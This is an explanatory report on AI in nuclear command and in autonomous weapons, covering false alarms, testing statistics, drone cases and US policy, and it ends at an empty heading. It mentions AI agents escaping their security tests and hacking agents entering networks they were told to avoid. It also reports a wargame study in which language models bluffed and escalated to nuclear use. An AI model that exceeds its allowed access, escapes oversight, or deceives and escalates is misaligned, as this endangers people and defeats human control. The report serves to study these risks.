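A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half that time or less. Both countries can fire their own missiles before the enemy's arrive, which is called launch on warning. A president would have only minutes to decide whether to do this, based on satellite and radar data, and couldn't recall the missiles afterwards.

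### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. The warning came from NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. The group adds that radar sites detected no attack either.

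The screens had shown a training scenario. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician who put the wrong tape into an operational computer, while GAO wrote only that test data had entered the live system by accident. Either way, the computer processed false input correctly, and nothing on the screens marked the attack as an exercise.

A faulty computer chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check the lines. These looked like real attack warnings, except that they gave the number of missiles as zero. On 3 June the chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so a test became a report of a large attack. Officers noticed that the numbers kept changing for no reason and that no satellite or radar had detected a launch.

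It happened again three days later. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, reports that some bomber crews had started their engines but the command plane hadn't moved. GAO later put the price of the chip at 46 cents and the combined cost of the fix, test procedures and facilities at more than $16 million. Part of the fix was a better error check. In the simplest version, the sender adds up the digits and transmits the total with the message. If 0000 arrives as 0200, the total no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message.

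On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The satellites were designed to detect the bright exhaust of rockets, but had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm before he could be sure. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that ground radar had shown nothing. As far as is publicly known, Soviet forces never went on alert in response to the warning.

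The response went furthest in 1979, when the false picture of an attack was the most complete. But tension between the United States and the Soviet Union was low at the time, which the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks made people sceptical from the start. Petrov's false alarm came at a tenser time, in 1983. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior officials feared a Western first strike that year, and that the KGB's main objective from 1981 was not to miss the preparations for one.

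A rough calculation shows how much such expectations matter. Suppose a system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100.

- If an attack comes on one day in 100,000, about one alarm in 1,000 is real.
- If a second, independent sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, an alarm that both sensors report has about a 50% chance of being real.
- If an officer believes that an attack is likely on one day in 100, he will reach the same 50% after the first alarm alone.

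The officer's fear has affected his judgement as a second sensor would, although it gives him no information about what is in the sky.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms had been. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter in 1980 that the automated parts of the system would occasionally mislead people. He added, according to Time, that there was no chance that anyone would take irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer information. GAO thought that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Brown was probably right about ambiguous information, but the screens in November 1979 clearly showed a full attack, and people doubted it only because they could check other sensors.

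### Launching and misinforming

A machine could start a nuclear war by launching weapons itself or by giving false information to a person who can launch them. The false alarms all posed the second risk.

No country is publicly known to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest to automatic launch in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, people in a bunker still had to make the final decision. A government might see an advantage in automating that decision. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system would carry it out, because a frightened leader couldn't back down. But that would also leave the leader unable to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

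AI could enter in four places, and in most of them it is much more likely to misinform than to launch.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. A model that mistakes sunlight for a rocket produces a false report. It could launch a missile only if engineers connected its output to the weapons with no people in between.

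**Intelligence analysis** takes days, so there is more time to catch a mistake. A model might read reports of submarines going to sea and commanders cancelling troops' leave, and wrongly conclude that an enemy is preparing to attack. Nobody would fire missiles because of that summary alone, but it could spread, as the chatbot's report about a Chinese ship did, and make the next alarm more believable.

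A language model could advise leaders by listing options and predicting how the enemy would respond. The president would still decide, but the model might leave out some of the available options.

The two dangers are hardest to separate in communications. Launch crews train to carry out any order that passes the authentication checks, so software that wrongly accepted a forged order could cause a launch even if it had no role in launch decisions. If software blocked genuine messages, leaders might think they were losing contact with their forces and feel pressure to use them while they still could.

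### Could AI prevent false alarms?

Agahi argues that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. In 1983, a program with data on the positions of the sun, the clouds and the satellite could have warned Petrov that a reflection was likely. In 1980, software could have detected that the reported number of missiles was changing in a way it would not in a real attack. If AI compared satellite and radar data in 30 seconds, instead of the six minutes that passed in 1979, leaders would also gain five and a half minutes to think.

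Developers would have to train such a model on simulated attacks, because nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. The false attack of 1979 was itself a simulation, and a model trained on similar scenarios might have classified it as real with high confidence.

AI might also hide the disagreements between sensors that exposed the false alarms. If a program combines every sensor into a single figure, say an 87% chance of attack, an officer may not notice that the satellites show missiles and the radars don't. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* argues that AI in nuclear operations will probably make miscalculation more likely, because people will lose effective control over decisions. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

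An AI program that could only cast doubt on a nuclear alarm, and never raise one, would add a check without removing any. Its mistakes would be missed attacks. With a Patriot battery, a missed attack can be as deadly as a false alarm, but a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after missing a warning, whereas it can't undo a launch. This would be less reassuring to countries that fear losing their whole arsenal in a first strike, and an enemy might try to fool the program into dismissing a real attack.

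### When a hack looks like a first strike

Some satellites, radars and radio networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detected the conventional ones that Iran fired at US troops in Iraq in 2020. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this "entanglement". An enemy can have an ordinary military reason to attack systems that their owner also needs for nuclear defence.

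Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are fighting a conventional war over an island:

1. The first country breaks into the network that directs the second country's conventional missiles, hoping to delay them.
2. Technicians in the second country discover the intrusion. The same network carries their nuclear orders.
3. They can't tell what the hackers want. Spying, delaying conventional missiles and disabling nuclear ones all begin with the same access, and hackers can add destructive code later.
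4. The second country moves its mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases so that they are harder to destroy.
5. The first country's satellites see the missiles moving, and its leaders suspect that a nuclear attack is coming.

A country whose nuclear warning or command systems are attacked has reason to fear a first strike. Such a strike would aim to destroy the country's nuclear weapons before it could use them, and an attacker would want to disable those systems first. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the US might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning or command systems.

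AI could make such misunderstandings more common. A country's hacking agents might break into a network they had been told to avoid, much as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their security tests in 2026. The country's leaders would sincerely deny the attack, but the other country would have little reason to believe them.

No hack is publicly known to have caused a nuclear alert. Governments could reduce the danger by giving nuclear forces their own networks, which is expensive. They could also promise not to hack each other's nuclear command systems, but none could easily check that the others were keeping the promise.

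### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders ask language models for advice in a crisis, it matters what the models tend to recommend. In February 2026, Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

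In every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced a move and secretly chose its actual move. The two could differ, so a model could bluff. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne scored each one to measure escalation. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four thresholds.

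| Threshold (score) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts (125) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The study's best-known figure is that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. Putting forces on alert was enough to count as signalling, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models used nuclear weapons. Still, each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

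All-out war was rare. Each model played 14 games, counting both sides when it played itself, so GPT-5.2's 14% represents two cases. Both resulted from random accidents in the simulation, which replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, though GPT-5.2's original choices were already severe. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. The median of its highest scores was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. But a missile warning also gives a leader little time to decide, and an adviser that becomes more aggressive under time pressure would give its worst advice when the leader most needed help.

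Earlier studies had similar findings. According to Payne, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several older models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US-China crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

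These results don't predict what a country would do. Payne's rules rewarded aggression. In games without a deadline, Claude escalated steadily and won all six of its games, while GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost all four of its games. A model trying to win had good reason to threaten nuclear war, and nobody would die if it went too far. Payne had also based the two countries loosely on the Cold War and given one of them a leader who liked taking risks. Different instructions might have produced calmer play.

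A government also makes decisions differently from a single player. Its leader hears from generals, diplomats and allies who disagree, and orders pass through people who may refuse them or ask for more time. The game had no equivalent of Petrov's choice in 1983. The simulations are better evidence of the advice a model might give than of what a president would do with it.

### Promises of human control

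In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had taken this position together. But their statement isn't a treaty, has no means of verification and doesn't define human control. It also covers only the decision to launch, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false warning from an AI system would not have violated it.

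American law covers slightly more. The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it US policy that AI shouldn't weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. The law therefore covers communications as well as launch, but it doesn't specifically address early warning, intelligence or advice. It is also a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it.

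The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review came closest to dealing with misinformation. It promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing" or carrying out the president's decision. But as at Minab, a person is a weak check without independent evidence, so whoever watches a warning screen also needs a second source.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) covers AI in nuclear command, control and communications as a whole. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. The resolution isn't binding, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. The United States voted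 against it a year after Biden and Xi agreed on human control, so a government can accept that principle and still reject UN involvement.

The five-yearly conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May 2026 without a joint document. It was the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. InDepthNews reports that negotiators had already removed a passage on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. Removing it didn't secure agreement, because disputes over other matters, including Iran's nuclear program, also divided the conference.

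A summit in Shenzhen in November briefly looked more promising. A week beforehand, Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that China, Russia and the United States were discussing an agreement to control the use of AI in the nuclear sphere. The three presidents then approved a text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), that doesn't mention AI. It repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks. Those talks could address the nuclear use of AI, as could the channel for AI incidents that the US and China had announced in September, but neither commits the countries to discussing it.

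By early December, 75 countries that belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons had called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons entirely under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

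## What testing can show and what engineering can limit

Armies test weapons before using them, and engineers build in limits to reduce the harm if a weapon fails. Tests can show that failures are uncommon, but they can rarely show that failures are uncommon enough for a large fleet of armed drones. The limits have to contain the failures that testing misses, and they can fail too.

### The rule of three

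A weapon that passes every trial may still have a failure rate above zero, because a weapon that seldom fails will often pass by luck. Statisticians therefore ask how high the rate could be before such luck becomes implausible. Call the failure rate p and the number of trials n:

1. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p.
2. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ.
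3. By convention, luck becomes implausible below 5%, so the upper bound is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
5. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, and it works well when there are more than about 30 trials. Medical researchers use it when a side effect never appears in a drug study. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't prove a drug harmless, and advises checking how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

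The F-16's collision-avoidance system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 1,670, or about 0.18%, which is one failure in about 560 recoveries. That is an excellent risk for a pilot who would otherwise die. But if 1,000 armed drones flew a mission and each had a 0.18% chance of attacking the wrong people, there would be nearly two wrong attacks per mission on average.

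Ruling out smaller failure rates takes far more trials:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 82 years |

A single failure along the way would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that some systems need such high reliability that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate it. It also explains what "95% confidence" means here. A weapon whose true failure rate is above the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing, but a weapon that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose an army tests 100 designs,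 of which 10 are safe and always pass, and the other 90 each have a 5% chance of passing. About 4 or 5 unsafe designs will pass along with the 10 safe ones, so nearly a third of the approved designs will be unsafe.

Evidence gathered before trials begin can reduce the number of trials needed. Zhao and colleagues start with engineers' existing confidence that a design meets its goal, then assume the worst case consistent with that belief. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million. By the paper's formula, about 830,000 failure-free trials would then make them 95% sure that the rate is below one in a million. If they were only 50% sure at first, they would need about 3.3 million, so their prior knowledge would not reduce the number of trials.

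Engineers can't check a trained model rule by rule, so Zhao and colleagues suggest getting this confidence from a separate safety system. That system contains no trained model and does something simple, such as stopping a car safely.

### What the trials leave out

The 1,670 recoveries came from only 103 flights. Recoveries on the same flight share an aircraft, a pilot and the weather, so they are not fully independent trials. If each flight counted as one trial, the upper bound would be about 2.9% instead of 0.18%. The right figure is probably between the two.

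A large total can also include few trials in the conditions that matter. If 2% of 1,670 trials took place at night, there were 33 night trials, and the upper bound for night use alone is about 9%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to subgroups of patients in the same way.

Developers can run many more trials in simulation than in the real world. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that automated or highly realistic simulation may make sufficient testing feasible for some systems. It is reasonable to hope for this with software that keeps a jet from hitting a mountain, because engineers know the mountain's shape, but a simulated town contains only the vehicles, clothes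 and behaviour that its programmers thought to include.

An enemy undermines the calculation more seriously, because he doesn't choose scenes at random. Suppose a drone misidentifies one scene in a million. Three million random trials might expose the fault, but an enemy who discovers that scene can recreate it every day, raising the failure rate in his sector from one in a million to nearly 100%.

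Finally, the trials describe only the software version tested, so strictly the count returns to zero after every update. Zhao and colleagues show how to carry over some evidence if engineers can justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. Keeping the same simple safety system provides some basis for such a belief. But retraining the main model changes which mistakes reach the safety system, which may be unable to stop some of them.

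### Weapons that keep learning

Unlike most models, one that keeps learning in the field changes without anyone releasing a new version. Ayeza Areej argues in Homeland Security News Wire that this undermines certification, which shows only that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at one time.

Suppose a fleet flies 1,000 missions a day, and its shared model learns from them every night. After a day without failures, the upper bound on that version's failure rate is 0.3% per mission, but the army uses a different version the next morning. A year of missions without failures on fixed software would lower the bound to about one in 120,000. If the model changes nightly, the army can combine the days' results only by assuming that no update made the model worse, which is what it needs to find out.

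If each drone learned separately, each version would have flown only one mission, and the army would know almost nothing about any of them. But drones that differ would be less likely to make the same mistake together.

A falling failure rate is not enough to show that a system is becoming safer, because an update that removes a hundred small mistakes can introduce one that kills people. Developers of self-driving cars count how often human drivers have to take over, and the count tends to fall. Zhao and colleagues find such trends useful for planning but advise against basing safety decisions on them.

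An army can avoid most of this by freezing the model in the field. Drones would still record what they see, but engineers would retrain the model at a base, test it and release it as a new version. This makes updates slower. If the enemy introduces a new camouflage and the tested update arrives a month later, the drones will miss its tanks in the meantime. Even ordinary updates are difficult for military institutions. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that these institutions built their rules around hardware that stays much the same for years, whereas a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does within a week.

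### Keeping a failure small

The simplest engineering limits restrict what, where and when a weapon may attack. Reducing the radius of the permitted area from 5 kilometres to 1 shrinks it from about 79 square kilometres to about 3. If people are spread evenly, that puts 96% fewer of them within reach of a mistake. But this limit depends on the weapon calculating its own position correctly. If false satellite signals shift that position by 500 metres, the permitted area shifts by 500 metres too.

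A time limit helps because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. A road that was empty ten minutes ago may now have a bus on it, and a two-hour-old observation is worth very little. Even a ten-minute limit leaves some risk, because a bus can arrive within that time. A clock error is unlikely to make the limit fail, since even the Patriot's faulty clock lost only a third of a second in 100 hours.

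Restricting the type of target is less reliable than it sounds, because the restriction depends on the same model whose mistakes it is meant to limit. If the software may attack only tanks, and its model labels a tractor as a tank, the tractor becomes a permitted target. The restriction works better when the weapon can recognise the target by something civilians rarely have, such as the signal of an air-defence radar.

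An **independent interlock** is a separate device that blocks an action unless some condition holds, such as a circuit that keeps a warhead unarmed outside a set area. Suppose the main software orders a wrong attack on one flight in 1,000, and the interlock fails to block one wrong attack in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a wrong attack gets through on one flight in a million. Engineers could check each part with about 3,000 trials, whereas testing the whole weapon to the one-in-a-million standard would take about 3 million.

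The benefit disappears if the software and the interlock share a weakness. If 1% of the software's wrong orders come from a fault that also disables the interlock, such as a false position that both rely on, wrong attacks get through on about one flight in 90,000. An interlock also needs a condition that a simple device can check. A circuit can compare a position with a boundary, but it can't tell whether a building is a school. Operators also must not be able to remove the lock by accident, as one did in 2025 with a single message to a Navy drone boat.

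Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless after a set time or when it loses contact. If 1% of these mechanisms fail, a thousand drones that find no target will leave ten live warheads on the ground. Blowing up the drone prevents this and keeps its software from the enemy, but the explosion may hurt anyone underneath.

Authenticated commands stop outsiders from giving a weapon orders, as long as nobody steals the key or breaks into the control station. To stop an attacker from recording a genuine order and resending it later, designers can number every message and have the weapon reject any message whose number it has already received. Neither measure protects against a mistaken order from the authorised operator.

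**Diverse software** is meant to keep one fault from reaching a whole fleet. Two teams write separate programs, and the weapon attacks only if both agree. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this approach with 27 versions of a program written by different students. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. One reason is that people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. Trained models can also share mistakes if both teams buy the same labelled images.

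An army could instead run one program on half its drones and the other on the rest. That would halve the number of drones that any one fault could affect, but the army would have two programs to test, patch and protect from hackers.

Staged updates limit the damage from a bad release by sending it to a few weapons first. By the rule of three, an army needs about 300 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs on one flight in 100. If it has 1,000 drones and updates ten first, each of the ten must fly 30 times, while the other 990 keep the old software, including any flaw the update was supposed to repair. A first stage held in July will miss a fault that appears only in snow, however many flights it includes.

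### With or without a radio link

A radio link lets an operator call off an attack when a child walks into view, but it also gives the enemy something to jam or take over. A weapon without a link resists jamming and takeover, but nobody can call off its attack after launch.

Jamming is the main reason armies want drones that can work without a link to an operator. Satellite navigation can also be jammed, and IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Russia's V2U drone compares its camera view with stored pictures of the terrain, probably so that it depends less on satellite signals. Drones that need no pilot would also spare soldiers a dangerous job, since drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine.

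How much safety a drone's link to its operator adds depends on how often the link works. Suppose one flight in 1,000 would end in a wrong attack if nobody intervened, and an operator with a working link would notice half of these errors in time. Without jamming, the link would prevent one wrong attack per 2,000 flights. If jamming left it working on only 30% of flights, it would prevent one per 6,700 or so. The link would then do more harm than good if an enemy could take over more than one flight in 6,700 and do as much harm with each as an accidental wrong attack does. If the enemy steered each drone into a crowd and killed ten times as many people, one takeover in 67,000 flights would cancel the benefit. Public records show few takeovers of armed weapons and a lot of jamming, so for now the link probably makes a drone safer, though much less so near a strong jammer.

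Designers must also decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. If it goes home or lands, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues the attack, the operator cannot stop it while the jamming lasts, even if he needs to.

Some designs reduce the risks from stolen keys and radio jamming. A receiver could accept an order to stop but no order to attack something new, so a thief with the key could waste the weapon but not aim it. A drone can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives the operator video and control that radio jamming doesn't affect. The cable's length limits the drone's range, and the cable can snag or break.

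Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that artillery shells can't be recalled either. Some experts even argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, because a drone that can check its target before striking may be safer than a shell that can't. This argument is strong when someone has aimed both at the same place, but weaker when the drone searches for an hour, because it can find a different target and a shell can't.

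### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators believe people programmed the drone to fly to that station. They believe it was then supposed to find its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, by itself.

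The deaths and the crash are well established, but the drones' autonomy is inferred. Ukrainian officials say the drones had no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew in the group, and none transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside such drones. The computers' unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising certain targets, including propane tanks.

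Of these findings, only the code bears directly on target selection, and the public has only the officials' description of it. A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, because the drone could have been following a preset route. The terrain pictures show how it could navigate. Nvidia confirmed that photographs from two other drones showed its Jetson Orin computer, but Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the Times article. That drone also crashed before reaching any target, so nobody could observe what it would have chosen.

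Even if the officials are right, the drone may have been only semi-autonomous under the US definition, because a person had picked a particular petrol station and the software had only to choose among the objects there. It is debatable whether one station's tanks and pumps count as a specific group of targets.

On this account, the drone was limited to a narrow area and a narrow type of target, but this protected no one because the area was a petrol station in a city. The immediate fault was in steering, not in recognising the target. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the drone had been "trained in virtual reality", which may have prepared it poorly for real walls, though nobody has shown that this caused the crash. A pilot with a video link might have flown round the wall but would then probably have hit the propane tanks, so the ability to recall a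 drone protects civilians only if its operator wants to spare them.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The reported Ukrainian case fits the definition of an autonomous weapon better, but the evidence is weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had sent out ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. By his account, the drones flew to a set area, searched it with onboard AI and attacked what they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all."

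Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck." No video of the attacks is public, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24, and Small Wars Journal reports that Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test. The later flights could show that soldiers were dead, but something else might have killed them on an active battlefield. The result also doesn't account for all ten drones, some of which may have crashed, missed or hit something the inspection didn't find.

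Accounts differ on why the test was not repeated. Channel 24 says it was because Ukrainian rules require a person to make the final decision, while one academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that drones fight better with people involved. According to its former defence minister, Ukraine has since carried out tests in occupied Crimea of other drones that select their own targets, with no reported deaths.

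The evidence about the Kargu-2 in Libya has a similar gap. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) notes that the UN panel's report left unclear whether any of these drones had killed anyone.

Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to investigate a possible crime. The missing records also make it hard to learn whether the weapon works, because a drone that sends nothing back and then explodes leaves no reliable test result. Even if all ten drones had flown perfectly and been recorded doing so, the exact calculation behind the rule of three would put the upper bound on their failure rate at about 26%.

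## National rules: who must approve, test and answer for military AI

For now, each country decides how much testing an autonomous weapon needs and who may approve it. Governments that met in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to spend two more years on proposals for shared rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The United States has the best-documented national system. Its central rule is a Pentagon policy, which the defense secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

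### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never clearly defined that phrase, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. It doesn't require a person to choose each target. A commander who sends a drone to search a valley for tanks could argue that he used enough judgment by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target.

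The Pentagon requires senior approval twice for most autonomous weapons. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before troops receive the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. Pentagon lawyers also take part in a weapons review, which checks that the weapon can be used lawfully.

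Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the area and time its commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for input. The directive's main text sets no maximum failure rate. A weapon with new algorithms or targets needs both approvals again only if the change takes it outside what officials approved before. Officials could disagree about whether retraining a model does that.

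The US Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review and leaves some systems out of the directive altogether:

| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and attacks the tanks it finds | Yes, twice |
| Drone that homes in on a tank its operator chose | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
| Autonomous program for cyberattacks | Directive doesn't apply |
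| Software that ranks buildings as possible targets | Directive doesn't apply |

The exemption for ship defence makes sense because a crew under missile attack has seconds to react and the gun fires at objects, not people. Leaving out targeting software is harder to defend. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't cover a program that recommends a building to bomb, although a wrong recommendation can kill as many people as a faulty missile. At Minab, the Tomahawks worked but the target list was faulty. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

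Officials can also waive the directive's requirements. A provision in the AGORA database of AI legislation would make notice of such waivers a requirement under federal law.

### The rewrite ordered in June

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, but also for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It doesn't specify how much human judgment the new text should require.

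A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for modest changes and complained that people routinely confuse the terms for different kinds of autonomy. Whether the Pentagon met the September deadline is unconfirmed.

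In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which it doesn't release publicly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the new version foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it, and that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice.

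### More AI, fewer testers

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth called for adoption at "wartime speed", as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes. He aimed to make the US military an "AI-first" force and told officials to write AI contracts that allow any lawful use. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon wants it running by October 2027, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress.

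The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) has shrunk. Under the directive, it sets standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for major programs and judges whether the weapons have met the standards. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The office has 173 programs on its list, which would be nearly four for each of the 46 people.

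Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work that others in the Pentagon already do. The Army, Navy and Air Force do run their own tests, so the cuts don't end all testing of new weapons. But a service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon wants it to pass, which is why Congress set up an independent office in the 1980s.

Fewer people also promote the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. These date from a 2021 memo and cover all its AI, including targeting software, but they aren't binding instructions. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results:

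- Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations.
- Four said their project's requirements didn't match the responsible-AI principles.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once troops had it.

Some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. Ten projects are also too few to represent 300. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three "don't knows" out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The staffing figure is more reliable. By February, the division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

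### Anthropic's two limits

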